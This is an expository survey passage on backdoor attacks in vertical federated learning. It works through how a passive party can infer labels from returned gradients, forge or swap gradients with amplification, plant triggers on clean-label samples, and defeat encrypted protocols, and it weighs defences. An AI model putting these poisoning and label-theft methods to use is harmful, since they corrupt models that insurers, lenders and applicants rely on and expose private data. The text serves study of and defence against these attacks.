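# Backdoor attacks in vertical federated learning: targeted and non-targeted poisoning by passive parties

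## How vertical federated learning works and who can harm whom

In vertical federated learning, several organisations train one machine-learning model on data about the same people. Each organisation holds different facts about them and keeps its raw records to itself. For example, a bank knows a customer's loans, while an online shop knows what the same customer buys. Normally only one organisation has the labels, which are the answers the model must learn to predict, such as which borrowers defaulted. In their survey *Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) call that organisation the active party and the others passive parties.

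In a backdoor attack, a participant tries to corrupt the joint model. In the best-known form, the attacker gets the model to return an answer the attacker has chosen whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present, and to work normally otherwise. Some authors use the term more broadly, for any attack by a participant that makes the predictions worse. The attacker in this literature is nearly always a passive party, which never sees the labels, and the victim is usually the active party.

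### One training step and one prediction

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arrangement with an insurance company, a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre. The insurer wants to judge the risk of each new applicant but has too little information of its own. Its two partners have activity data and medical data on many of the same people. Suppose the insurer sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, and knows each existing customer's class from past claims. The insurer is then the active party, and the wearable maker and the healthcare centre are the passive parties.

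The three parties first agree on what the partners earn, which kind of model each will run, and that all of them will take part in later predictions as well as in training. Zhao and colleagues point out that the insurer has no duty to tell its partners what the model is for. The wearable maker, which has the heart rates, may therefore not know that there are three classes, let alone what they mean. The insurer knows the task and the labels but sees no heart rates or diagnoses.

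Before training, the parties use private set intersection, a family of cryptographic techniques, to find the customers they have in common without exposing the rest of anyone's list. Training then runs in rounds. In each round, the insurer chooses a small batch of customers and sends their identifiers to its partners. Suppose the batch is one customer, whom the insurer has on file as high risk. The wearable maker runs its records on that person through its own bottom model, often a neural network. The output is an embedding, a vector of numbers that nobody can read as health data. The clinic does the same with its own records and bottom model, and so does the insurer if it has features to contribute. Each partner sends its embedding to the insurer.

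The insurer combines the embeddings in the top model to get a prediction. In the simplest design, the top model is a fixed rule that adds the embeddings and turns the total into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. In this example, each embedding has one number per risk class, in the order low, medium, high. The wearable maker sends (0.2, 0.1, 1.0), the clinic sends (0.3, 0.4, 0.9), and the insurer's own application form yields (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). The total is (1.0, 1.0, 2.0), and softmax gives 21% for low, 21% for medium and 58% for high. The insurer knows that the right answer is high, so it can compute the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right class, here about 0.55. If the right answer were low,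 the loss would be about 1.55.

Many systems instead have a trainable top model, usually a small neural network. The 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues calls these systems splitVFL and those with a fixed top model aggVFL. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey for these terms but bases the distinction on whether the active party has its own features, which the survey treats as a separate question.

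The other half of the step runs backwards. The insurer adjusts the weights of the top model, if it has any, so as to lower the loss. It also works out, for each party, how the loss would change if each number in that party's embedding rose slightly. This vector is the returned gradient, and the insurer sends it back, because a passive party has no labels and cannot compute the loss for itself. If $H$ is the wearable maker's embedding and $\theta$ the weights of its bottom model, the chain rule gives

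$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta}.$$

The insurer supplies $\partial \ell/\partial H$, and the wearable maker computes $\partial H/\partial \theta$ on its own machines. The wearable maker then moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The parties repeat this with each new batch until the model stops improving.

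The basic protocol does not check that an embedding came from the agreed records and the bottom model, or that the wearable maker updated its weights with the gradient it received. The gradient also depends on the true label, so it can reveal that label to a party that should not have it.

Prediction uses only the forward pass, with no labels or gradients. When a new applicant arrives, the insurer sends the applicant's identifier to the wearable maker and the clinic, they return their embeddings, and the top model produces a risk class. Both partners have to take part in every prediction because each holds part of the model.

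In horizontal federated learning, which is older and better studied than the vertical kind, the participants hold the same kinds of facts about different people. Google's keyboard is the standard example. Each phone holds its own user's typing, and the phones jointly train a model that predicts the next word. Every client has labels for its own data and a full copy of the model. It trains the copy and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them in proportion to how much data each client trained on (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*). After training, each client makes predictions by itself.

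*Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020), which describes itself as the first systematic study of backdoors in the vertical setting, compares an attacker's position in horizontal and vertical federated learning. A malicious phone knows the labels and has the whole model, but the server averages its update with everyone else's; with ten equal clients, nine-tenths of the result comes from the others. A malicious wearable maker has no labels and only its own bottom model, but its contribution isn't diluted by averaging, because it supplies part of the input for every customer in every batch. Liu, Lou and colleagues add a difference that appears after training. A malicious phone cannot directly interfere with another phone's predictions, so it has to plant a trigger in the shared model beforehand. The wearable maker still takes part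 when the insurer makes a prediction, so it can send false information then.

### A chosen label or none

The wearable maker might want certain applicants to come out as low risk, say because it sells its devices with a promise of cheaper cover. Or it might only want the insurer's model to be bad. The 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues divides attacks on this basis, by whether or not the attacker has a determinate target. In a targeted backdoor attack the attacker wants a model that does well on the original task and on a hidden one. The survey's authors write the aim as

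$$\min_{\Theta}\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{clean}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}\ell(\hat y_i,\,y_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{poisoned}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{poisoned}}\ell(\hat y_i,\,\tau).$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the weights of all the models, $\hat y_i$ for the prediction on customer $i$, $y_i$ for the true label, and $\tau$ for the target label. The left sum is small when the model is right about untouched customers, and the right sum is small when the model gives the target label, e.g. low risk, to customers whose records or embeddings carry the trigger, whatever their true class.

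Each sum has its own divisor, which gives the backdoor a lot of weight. With 9,900 clean customers and 100 poisoned ones, an error on one poisoned customer counts as much as the same error on 99 clean ones. The formula describes the attacker's goal, but the wearable maker cannot minimise it directly because it has neither the labels nor the top model. The insurer has both, but it minimises the ordinary loss with the true labels. The attacker therefore has to reduce the right-hand sum indirectly, through what it puts into its embeddings and what it does with the returned gradients.

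A non-targeted attack, in the survey's sense, has no such target. The attacker wants to keep training from settling on a good model, or to lower performance on the original task, and does not care which wrong answers the model gives. The survey gives no objective function for this kind of attack. Its examples are inputs that the attacker alters to mislead the model, random noise, and missing features. Missing features fit oddly in this group, because the survey describes them as a simulation of an unstable network on which an embedding fails to arrive. Defining these attacks by the absence of a target therefore includes accidental network failures as well as deliberate sabotage.

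The targeted attack also requires more knowledge than the non-targeted one. To get applicants classified as low risk, the wearable maker needs some idea of what low risk looks like in its own embeddings or gradients, so it needs at least one label or a way to infer one. It can send noise without knowing any labels.

Researchers judge a targeted attack by main-task accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on untouched samples, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered samples that receive the target label. Suppose the insurer's model is right about 880 of 1,000 ordinary applicants and returns "low" for 190 of 200 applicants whose data carry the trigger. Main-task accuracy is then 88% and the attack success rate is 95%. The attacker wants both to be high, because a visible fall in ordinary accuracy would alert the insurer. *RVFR*, a 2021 workshop paper on a defence by Liu, Xie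 and colleagues, reports 86.6% main-task accuracy and a 99.3% attack success rate for an undefended system with two feature-holding participants. A non-targeted attack has no target label, so researchers measure it by the drop in main-task accuracy.

Both measures can be misleading. If 60 of the 200 triggered applicants were in fact low risk, a trigger that did nothing could still score about 30%. Studies differ on whether they exclude such applicants. Excluding them here, assuming all 60 are among the 190, gives 130 of 140, or 93%. Accuracy can be misleading when one class dominates. If 900 of 1,000 applicants are low risk, a model that always predicts low risk is right 90% of the time, but its accuracy averaged over the three classes is only 33%.

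### What counts as a backdoor

Other sources use different terms from the survey's. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST, the US standards institute, reserves "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger, a pattern that the attacker puts into both training samples and later test samples. The attacker therefore needs control of both. NIST calls indiscriminate degradation availability poisoning. Zhao and colleagues also define backdoors by the trigger. In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues separate backdoors from Byzantine attacks, in which participants send arbitrary or harmful messages, because a backdoor attacker does not want to prevent convergence. Liang and colleagues count backdoors as one kind of targeted poisoning and call general degradation untargeted poisoning. Yang and colleagues, who work on vertical federated learning with graph data, divide attacks as the survey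 does but call them adversarial attacks. Depending on the source, a wearable maker that sends noise throughout training is therefore carrying out a non-targeted backdoor attack, a Byzantine attack, availability poisoning, untargeted poisoning or an adversarial attack.

The sources also define "targeted" differently. In the survey's formula, the target is a label. NIST uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the prediction on a few particular samples, and it puts backdoors in a separate category. For Liang and colleagues, the target is a sub-task, such as recognizing one handwritten digit, and they include attacks that only make the model worse at it. Suppose an attacker made the insurer's model bad at spotting high-risk applicants, without caring whether they were rated low or medium. That would be a targeted attack by Liang and colleagues' definition, but it has no obvious place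 in the survey's scheme.

The clearest disagreement over classification concerns a single attack. In *ADI*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) describe adversarial dominating inputs: once one participant submits such an input, the joint prediction hardly depends on what the others submit. The 2022 survey classifies these as targeted attacks, while Liu and colleagues (2026) classify them as untargeted. *ADI* gives some support to both. Its formal definition requires only that the output vary by no more than a small amount when the other participants' inputs change, and it leaves open which output that is. Its stricter practical test counts how often the output equals a label that the attacker has specified, and an input passes only if this happens for at least 95% of the other participants' inputs, or 99% in the harder version. Pang and colleagues also state that they aim at a specified label.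 The attack as they carried it out is therefore targeted, and the survey's classification is the better one. Even the 2026 paper describes these inputs as steering predictions toward the attacker's intended outcome, which fits poorly with calling them untargeted.

Pang and colleagues attack a model that has already been trained honestly. NIST uses "poisoning" for attacks during training and "evasion" for attacks that alter the inputs of a finished model. Two of the five entries in the survey's table of backdoor attacks, the dominating inputs and Graph-Fraudster (an attack on systems that learn from graphs), act only at prediction time, so they are not poisoning in the strict sense. The dominating inputs also do not fit the survey's own formula, which describes a search over the weights $\Theta$, because the attacker searches for an input while the weights stay fixed.

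Such an attack has little to do with training, as the earlier arithmetic shows. If the wearable maker sends (4.0, 0.1, 0.0) instead of (0.2, 0.1, 1.0), the total becomes (4.8, 1.0, 1.0), and the same high-risk customer is classified as low risk with a probability of 96%, without any change to the insurer's model.

Liu and colleagues (2026) take this as a reason to widen the term. They use "triggerless backdoor" for an attack in which a passive party follows the protocol throughout training and substitutes false embeddings only at prediction time. They argue that attackers in horizontal federated learning plant triggers because they lack access later, whereas a passive party keeps it. They are right about access, but a triggerless backdoor is a contradiction in terms under NIST's definition. The wider use also obscures the fact that a planted trigger leaves a flaw in the trained model, while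 false embeddings do not. An insurer that inspected every training round might catch a planted trigger, but would find nothing wrong with a partner that behaved until the first real applicant arrived. It is safer to state separately whether an attacker has a chosen label and whether it acts in training, at prediction time or both.

### Who the victim is

Liu and colleagues write in their survey that passive parties are typically the attackers, and that "the active party is the victim since only the active party has labels". Their conclusion is mostly right, but labels are a poor explanation of it. The insurer is exposed because it owns the task and acts on the predictions. When the model wrongly predicts low risk for a high-risk applicant, the insurer sells a policy too cheaply and later pays the claims. The wearable maker and the clinic make no decisions based on that prediction. The survey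 also describes some published systems in which every party may see the labels. If the insurer shared its labels with the clinic in this way, it would still be the party that writes the policies and loses money from a corrupted model.

Because the insurer holds the labels, it could plant a backdoor without a clever attack. Liu and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper that the active party need only change the labels of the poisoned samples and send out gradients of the backdoor loss instead of the true ones. The rest of the protocol runs as before, and a passive party that never sees labels would have little chance of noticing. They study the passive attacker instead, which they consider both the harder problem and the more likely one in practice. The insurer also has less motive to attack, since corrupting its own labels would damage a model that it had paid for and meant to use.

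That reasoning weakens when other parties also rely on the predictions. Pang and colleagues describe systems in which a coordinator returns the joint result to both participants, such as a financial-technology firm and a bank that together predict credit scores. In their typical set-up, participant A also holds the labels, and A is their label for the adversary. They imagine the firm forcing a high score for people whose records at the bank are poor. A bank that lends on such a score is a victim even though it does not hold the labels.

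Honest passive parties can also lose money through the way they are paid. Pang and colleagues note that participants often earn a fee according to how much their data mattered to each prediction. If the wearable maker's input dominates the result, the clinic's records appear to contribute nothing, and the clinic loses its fee even though its data were sound. Catching the culprit may then create more work for the clinic. Zhao and colleagues observe that because every party takes part in prediction, removing one typically means rebuilding the whole system from scratch, so the clinic would have to go through training again.

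Applicants can also be harmed, although they take no part in the protocol. Someone whom the model wrongly rates as high risk pays more or gets no cover. A non-targeted attack can spread such errors over people with no connection to the attacker, while a targeted attack that favours low risk benefits the applicants whose records contain the trigger, some of whom may be colluding with the attacker. Attack success rate and main-task accuracy do not distinguish these outcomes, because a healthy applicant refused cover and a sick one accepted at a discount each count as one wrong label.

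Zhao and colleagues nonetheless assign defence to the active party, here the insurer, because it runs the system. The insurer receives every partner's embeddings, can compare them, and decides what gradients to send back, but it cannot see the raw records or bottom models behind the embeddings. The clinic sees only its own messages, so it cannot tell whether the wearable maker is cheating, even when its own fee or patients are at stake.

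## What returned gradients reveal, and the first planted label

In the simplest kind of system, a passive party can read the true label straight off the returned gradient.

### Reading the label and replacing it

Take the fixed top model, which adds the parties' embeddings and applies softmax. Let $z$ be the total, with one number per class, $p_j$ the predicted probability of class $j$, and $y$ the true class. The cross-entropy loss is

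$$\ell=-\ln p_y=-z_y+\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

A slight rise in $z_j$ changes the second term at the rate $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_j$. It changes the first term only if $j$ is the true class, and then at the rate $-1$. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}p_j & \text{if } j\neq y,\\ p_j-1 & \text{if } j=y.\end{cases}$$

Because the total is a plain sum, adding a little to one entry of any party's embedding adds the same amount to that entry of the total. Every party therefore receives the same gradient vector. Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so subtracting 1 for the true class makes that entry negative and leaves the others positive. A passive party can read the label by finding the negative entry, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in a 2020 study. In a 2022 survey, Liu and colleagues call this method direct label inference and report accuracy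 of up to 100% when the top model is fixed.

Suppose the insurer's model gives a customer probabilities of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for low, medium and high risk, and the true class is high. The wearable maker gets back (0.2, 0.5, −0.7). The third entry is negative, so the customer belongs to the third class. The wearable maker also recovers the joint prediction, which the insurer never sent it, by adding 1 to that entry.

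The position of the minus sign shows which customers share a class, but not what that class means. After one pass through the data, the wearable maker can sort every customer into three groups without knowing which group the insurer calls low risk. To identify the groups, it needs one customer whose class it knows from elsewhere, or later evidence of how the insurer treats each group.

Once the wearable maker knows the position of "low", it can replace the label by adding 1 to the entry for the true class and subtracting 1 from the entry for the class it wants. This turns (0.2, 0.5, −0.7) into (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), which is the gradient the insurer would have returned if its file had listed the customer as low risk. The wearable maker does this only for customers whose records carry the trigger, and trains its bottom model on the altered gradients. The bottom model then learns to produce an embedding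 that favours "low" when the trigger is present.

The honest parties' updates counteract the forged one. In a simplified case where each embedding moves one full step against the gradient its owner uses, the clinic's and the insurer's embeddings each move by (−0.2, −0.5, +0.7) and the wearable maker's by (+0.8, −0.5, −0.3). The total moves by (+0.4, −1.5, +1.1), which still favours "high". If the wearable maker multiplies its forged gradient by 10, the total moves by (+7.6, −6.0, −1.6), which favours "low". The honest parties also can't see the trigger, because it sits in features they do not hold. They can learn to correct for particular training customers, but they have no general way to recognise a new applicant who carries the trigger.

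How much the leak matters depends on how common such top models are. *Secure and Fast Asynchronous Vertical Federated Learning via Cascaded Hybrid Optimization* (2023), which tests direct inference on handwritten digits, calls a server that only sums its clients' outputs too vulnerable to be a fair test. But the design is not unusual. In the 2022 survey's table of cryptographic protections, 19 of 22 entries have a fixed top model, most of them for logistic regression or decision trees.

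### When the top model has its own weights

With a trainable top model, positions in the embedding no longer correspond to classes. Suppose the wearable maker now sends two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the insurer's top model adds $h_1+2h_2$ to the score for low, $-h_1+h_2$ to the score for medium and $2h_1-h_2$ to the score for high. The softmax gradient is the same as before, but the insurer passes it back through these weights. With predictions of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the wearable maker receives (−1.7, 1.6) if the true class is high, (1.3, −0.4) if it is medium and (−0.7, −1.4) if it is low. The position of a negative entry therefore no longer identifies the true class. The wearable maker does not know the weights, which change after every batch, and the embedding need not have as many numbers as there are classes.

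The three vectors still differ, so the top model hides the simple pattern without removing the information. With only two classes, it hides very little. The softmax gradient is a positive multiple of (1, −1) for one class and a negative multiple for the other, and a single layer of weights turns these into vectors that point in exactly opposite directions. Extra layers make this pattern less clear, but the survey lists two attacks on binary tasks that work even with a trainable top model, one using the gradient's direction and the other its length. *LabObf* (2024) describes a similar test, in which the attacker computes a gradient for each possible label and picks the label whose gradient is closer to the real one. For more classes, *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen et al., 2025) uses the gradients to collect samples of the target class, and other later attacks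 cluster gradients or embeddings.

Embeddings themselves may reveal less about labels than many attackers have assumed. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Across five image datasets, the highest value in the top model was between 13 and 307 times the highest value in the bottom models, and the ratio grew as they added passive parties. The bottom models mostly extract features and leave the active party to map them to labels. This makes it harder for an attacker to infer labels from a trained bottom model's output, but it does not bear directly on attacks that use the gradients during training.

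### Gradient replacement

In 2020, Liu and colleagues worked around the trainable top model with an attack that doesn't infer labels. The attacker needs one clean sample that it knows to be in the target class, and it records the gradient it receives each time this sample appears in a batch. When a triggered sample appears, the attacker replaces that sample's gradient with the recorded one, multiplied by an amplification factor $\gamma$, and updates its bottom model as usual. The attacker doesn't need to interpret the recorded gradient. It can be used to change an embedding so that the top model assigns the target label a higher probability, and the attacker applies it to triggered samples instead of the clean one it came from.

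The returned gradient is only an approximate guide for the triggered customers. The active party computed it from the known customer's embedding and what the other parties hold on that customer, and the triggered customers differ in both. The gradient is also often out of date, because in a training set of 60,000 with batches of 64, a single sample appears about once every 940 batches.

The recorded gradient also shrinks during training. If a fixed top model predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the wearable maker's one known low-risk customer, the gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Once the model is nearly sure of that customer, at (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), the gradient is only (−0.05, 0.04, 0.01). Multiplying by $\gamma = 10$ brings it back to a useful size, (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The 2020 study treats $\gamma$ only as an adjustable setting, but the shrinking gradient and the honest parties' resistance are both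 reasons to expect the attack to need it.

A trainable top model can also learn to undo the backdoor. The attacker's bottom model may learn to produce a distinctive embedding for triggered customers, but the active party still trains the top model on those customers' true labels. The top model can then learn to map that embedding to "high", and the backdoor fails. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues had the attacker send a random vector in place of the poisoned embedding for every triggered training sample, so the top model never trains on the poisoned embedding with a true label. The attacker first sends the poisoned embedding at prediction time, and the top model will probably treat it like the known target sample. In the experiments, the random vectors were Gaussian noise with a variance of one millionth, so the attacker was effectively sending zeros.

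The attack requires knowing one sample that belongs to the target class. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such a label is usually not too difficult to get. Zhao and colleagues call the same assumption unlikely to hold, since the active party can keep the task to itself. An attacker who doesn't know what the target class is can't use a method that starts from a member of it. Both papers can be right about different systems. A partner of a bank that predicts loan defaults may well know somebody who defaulted. But if an insurer sorts people into its own bands, a partner would need one of those people to learn their band and pass it on.

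### The 2020 experiments

The study appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and its three authors worked at WeBank, a Chinese bank. Their experiments had an active party, C, that held only the labels, and two passive parties, A and B, of which B was the attacker. The bottom models were very small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The paper derives label replacement for the fixed top model, but all of its backdoor experiments used gradient replacement, and they added the random vectors when the top model was trainable.

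One of the two datasets was NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images with text tags. A held 634 image features and B held 1,000 text features, a natural division between two organisations. Liu and colleagues kept five classes: buildings, grass, animal, water and person. The trigger was a pattern already in the data, a last text feature equal to 1, which occurred in 152 of the 60,000 training samples (about 0.25%). Of these samples, 125 were animals and only three were buildings, so the team chose "buildings" as the target label.

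The other dataset was MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A got the top 14 rows of each image and B the bottom 14, though no real pair of companies would divide data this way. The trigger here was artificial, consisting of four pixels near the bottom right corner turned to full brightness. It was added to 600 randomly chosen images of the 60,000 in the training set (1%) and to 100 of the 10,000 test images.

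With a fixed top model, the attack worked on both datasets. Backdoor and main-task accuracy both stayed high over a range of amplification factors, and the remaining tests used a factor of 10. The paper reports the backdoor results only as charts, so there is no exact attack success rate to compare with later work. On NUS-WIDE, the average predicted score for "buildings" among triggered samples rose well above the scores for the other classes. Few of those samples were actually buildings, and none of the 102 in the test set were, so samples already in the target class cannot account for much of the effect. However, the backdoor was checked on "the poisoned data", and the paper doesn't specify whether this means the training or the test part. Success on the training part could be partly memorisation.

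The insurer in the running example could not rely on a validation set, i.e. labelled samples it keeps aside to check the model. On NUS-WIDE, if the model misclassified all 102 triggered test samples, accuracy over the full 40,000 would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. Liu and colleagues rejected validation as a general defence for this reason.

The study tested three other changes. The first made the top model trainable by joining the parties' outputs end to end and adding a layer of 32 nodes. This raised ordinary accuracy from 95.7% to 97.1% on MNIST and from 88.5% to 88.7% on NUS-WIDE. It stopped the backdoor on MNIST but not on NUS-WIDE. The study does not explain why, and the two datasets differ in too many ways to guess the cause: the number of classes, the share of poisoned samples, the division of the features, and the trigger, which was natural in one and painted on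 in the other.

The next experiment kept the trainable top model and added Gaussian or Laplacian noise to the gradients to defend NUS-WIDE, with 20 runs per setting to reduce the effect of chance. Noise with a variance above 0.05 clearly weakened the backdoor but also lowered main-task accuracy. Clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, had less effect than noise. The paper describes this approach as differential privacy, a formal guarantee about how much any one person's data can affect what others see, but reports only the amounts of noise, not a guarantee.

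Gradient sparsification did better. The active party sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero before sending it, and saves the omitted values to add to later messages. On NUS-WIDE with a trainable top model, this weakened the backdoor without hurting main-task accuracy. The paper therefore recommended combining a trainable top model with sparsification.

That advice rests on one dataset and one attacker who did not adapt to the defence, and a follow-up by some of the same authors went against it. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) found that sparsification left the backdoor strong and main-task accuracy low. They tested very high drop rates, from 99.0% to 99.9%, and describe a system with a fixed top model, whereas the good result of 2020 came from a trainable one. The two findings therefore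 do not directly contradict each other, but the earlier one is not enough to establish sparsification as a remedy. Liu, Zou and colleagues preferred an autoencoder that disguises the labels.

The small 2020 study showed that a participant who knew the label of only one sample could plant a chosen label in a joint model. It does not establish how often the attack would work elsewhere, because the networks were tiny, a single attacker held one of only two feature sets, and the results with a trainable top model were split evenly between two datasets. The 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues could have provided more evidence, but the 2020 attack is not among the nine it covers.

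### Labels from averaged gradients

So far the wearable maker has seen a separate gradient for each customer. An obvious precaution is to encrypt these messages. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible without stopping the training, because it lets a party do certain sums on encrypted numbers and get the encrypted answer. The follow-up of 2021 describes such a system:

- A trusted third party creates the keys and gives everyone the public one, which can encrypt but not decrypt.
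- The passive parties encrypt their embeddings, and the active party computes an encrypted gradient for each sample.
- Each passive party combines these with its own local derivatives to get the encrypted gradient of its weights, averaged over the batch. It adds a random mask and sends the result to the third party.
- The third party decrypts the masked numbers and returns them, and the passive party removes the mask and updates its weights.

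The wearable maker thus sees only an average over the batch, which mixes the minus signs of different customers. Liu and colleagues showed that this average is often unsafe to share with a fixed softmax top model, though many designers had presumed it was safe.

Their argument concerns the last layer of the attacker's bottom model. Say this layer takes $M$ inputs per customer and puts out one number for each of $C$ classes, and that the batch has $B$ customers. Write $U$ for the table of per-customer gradients, with $C$ rows and $B$ columns, which the attacker wants. Write $A$ for the table of inputs to the last layer, with $B$ rows and $M$ columns, which the attacker computed itself. The gradient of the last layer's weights is then

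$$Q=UA,$$

up to the division by $B$. The attacker knows $Q$ and $A$, so this is a set of ordinary linear equations. Each class gives $M$ equations in $B$ unknowns. If the batch is no larger than $M$ and the customers' inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, there is exactly one solution, and the minus signs in it give every label.

With two customers one can do this by hand. Suppose the inputs to the wearable maker's last layer are (1, 2) for the first customer and (3, 1) for the second, and that the row of $Q$ for high risk, summed over the two, is (−0.1, −1.2). If $x$ and $y$ are the two customers' entries for high risk, then

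$$x+3y=-0.1,\qquad 2x+y=-1.2,$$

which gives $x=-0.7$ and $y=0.2$. The first customer is high risk and the second is not. Averaging hid nothing, because the wearable maker knew how much each customer had contributed to the average.

Similar methods exist for logistic regression, a simple linear model that many companies still use. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes one by Hu and colleagues that reads labels from the signs of the coefficients. It requires small initial weights and a batch size no larger than the attacker's number of features. Another method, by Tan and colleagues, solves linear equations to recover the encrypted part of the gradient.

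For larger batches the equations have many solutions, but most of them cannot be softmax gradients. Each customer's column must contain exactly one negative entry and add up to zero, and the attacker needs only the position of the negative entry. Liu and colleagues exploit these constraints through gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random guesses for the labels and the other party's embeddings, computes the averaged gradient they would produce, and adjusts the guesses step by step until that gradient matches the one it received.

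On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this method recovered 97.7% of the labels with batches of 128, 93.4% with 512 and 89.3% with 2,048. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were surprisingly higher, at 99.9%, 96.9% and 92.2%. The paper suggests that a greater variety of labels leaves fewer combinations to search, though accuracy fell on NUS-WIDE when all 81 of its classes were used.

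These numbers are high for an attacker with no labelled samples, but *LabObf* notes that the method works only if the top model is a single softmax layer. *LEA* (2026) similarly criticizes existing label inference attacks because each fits only one setting and type of model. If an insurer added a hidden layer, the equations the proof relies on would no longer hold.

### Why encryption does not remove the backdoor

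Encryption that hides the labels may still let an attacker plant one. To replace a label, the wearable maker adds 1 to one entry of the gradient and subtracts 1 from another, and homomorphic encryption allows both operations on encrypted numbers. Without reading either entry, the wearable maker can encrypt 1 with the public key, add it to the encrypted −0.7 and subtract it from the encrypted 0.2. The results are encryptions of 0.3 and −0.8, the forged gradient from the earlier example.

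This version still requires the true label, so the attacker would first have to watch a training run and infer the labels from the averaged gradients. Gradient replacement avoids that step because the attacker can copy an encrypted gradient without decrypting it. In the 2021 version, the attacker sends the embedding of a triggered customer in place of the embedding of a customer it knows to be in the target class. The active party computes the gradient as if the embedding belonged to the known customer, and the attacker uses that gradient, still encrypted and multiplied by $\gamma$, to train on the triggered customer. Liu and colleagues compare this to stealing the known customer's identity.

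They tested the backdoor on MNIST, NUS-WIDE and the two CIFAR datasets, with ten known target samples each time, although they state that one is enough. Backdoor accuracy passed 90% in some settings while main-task accuracy stayed high. When they set the amplification too high, the backdoor still worked but the main task failed, and they again chose a factor of 10. The results are in charts, as in 2020, but this time the measure of success is clear. A triggered sample counted as a success if the system assigned it the target class instead of its original one.

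Homomorphic encryption is useful because decrypting the final result gives the same answer as working with the plain numbers. The 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that cryptographic defences are generally ineffective against backdoors, since they preserve the computed outputs. Encrypting a set of false messages therefore doesn't change the backdoored model they produce. The insurer may even be worse off, because it can no longer inspect the embeddings for anything strange.

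Stronger cryptographic protocols can help. The 2021 system leaves each bottom model's averaged gradients visible, while stronger protocols also hide these, which would prevent gradient inversion during training. Some protocols can also detect a party that departs from the agreed computation. But in the survey's table of cryptographic protections, only one of the 22 entries assumes a malicious participant. The other 21 assume participants who may be curious but follow the protocol, which a party that swaps gradients does not do. Even a protocol that enforced every step would generally check only that the wearable maker had processed its input correctly, not that the heart rates were real.

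## Experiments that plant a chosen label during training

In the attack Liu and colleagues published in 2020, the attacker trained its own bottom model on a swapped gradient. Later attackers mostly poison what the active party trains on. Zhao and colleagues describe the steps these attacks share. The attacker obtains or infers labels for some training samples. It then adds a chosen trigger to samples with the target label, so that the joint model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to any sample it wants misclassified.

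The wearable maker needs to know customers' labels because it cannot change them. In an ordinary backdoor attack, someone who controls the training data can put a trigger on a picture of a dog and relabel it "cat". If the wearable maker adds its trigger to the records of high-risk customers, the insurer trains the model to associate the trigger with "high", which is the opposite of what the wearable maker wants. If it picks customers at random, the trigger appears in all three classes and the model does not learn to associate it with any one class. The wearable maker has to find customers who really are low risk and add the trigger to their records. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every poisoned sample keeps its true label.

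Three groups published such attacks in 2023. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds the trigger to the attacker's embedding. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) and *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) add it to the raw features. The last two groups both named their attack BadVFL, but their methods have little in common. Shen et al. (2025) later published label-free backdoor attacks (LFBA), which also poison local data.

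### Finding samples of the target class

Bai and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows one sample of the target class, and they used it to test whether other samples belong to that class. The attacker sends a customer's true embedding and records the length of the returned gradient. The next time this customer appears in training, the attacker sends the known sample's embedding instead and compares the two lengths. If the customer belongs to another class, the false embedding makes the prediction worse, so the loss rises and the gradient gets longer.

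The fixed top model from the earlier examples illustrates the effect, although an attacker could read the label directly with that model. Suppose a high-risk customer gets probabilities of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for low, medium and high. The gradient is (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), and its length is about 0.24. If the attacker substitutes the embedding of a known low-risk customer, the prediction might move to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The gradient would then be (0.7, 0.1, −0.8), more than four times as long. For a customer who really was low risk, the swap would change little. The attacker accepts a customer as low risk if the ratio of the new gradient's length to the original's is below a threshold and the original gradient was short.

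Each swap gives the top model a false embedding to learn from, so Bai and colleagues limited the number of swaps. They trained a small classifier on the attacker's embeddings, using the results of earlier swaps, and tested only the most promising candidates (14 in each batch of 128 on MNIST and CIFAR-10). They also varied the embedding they swapped in, since the server might notice the same vector arriving for many customers. On their six datasets, 90% to 96% of the samples the method picked out belonged to the target class.

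Xuan and colleagues also started from one known sample and substituted it for others, but they compared the directions of the gradients. Suppose the top model is a single layer, and let $W_j$ be the weights that connect the attacker's embedding $h$ to the score for class $j$. The gradient is then

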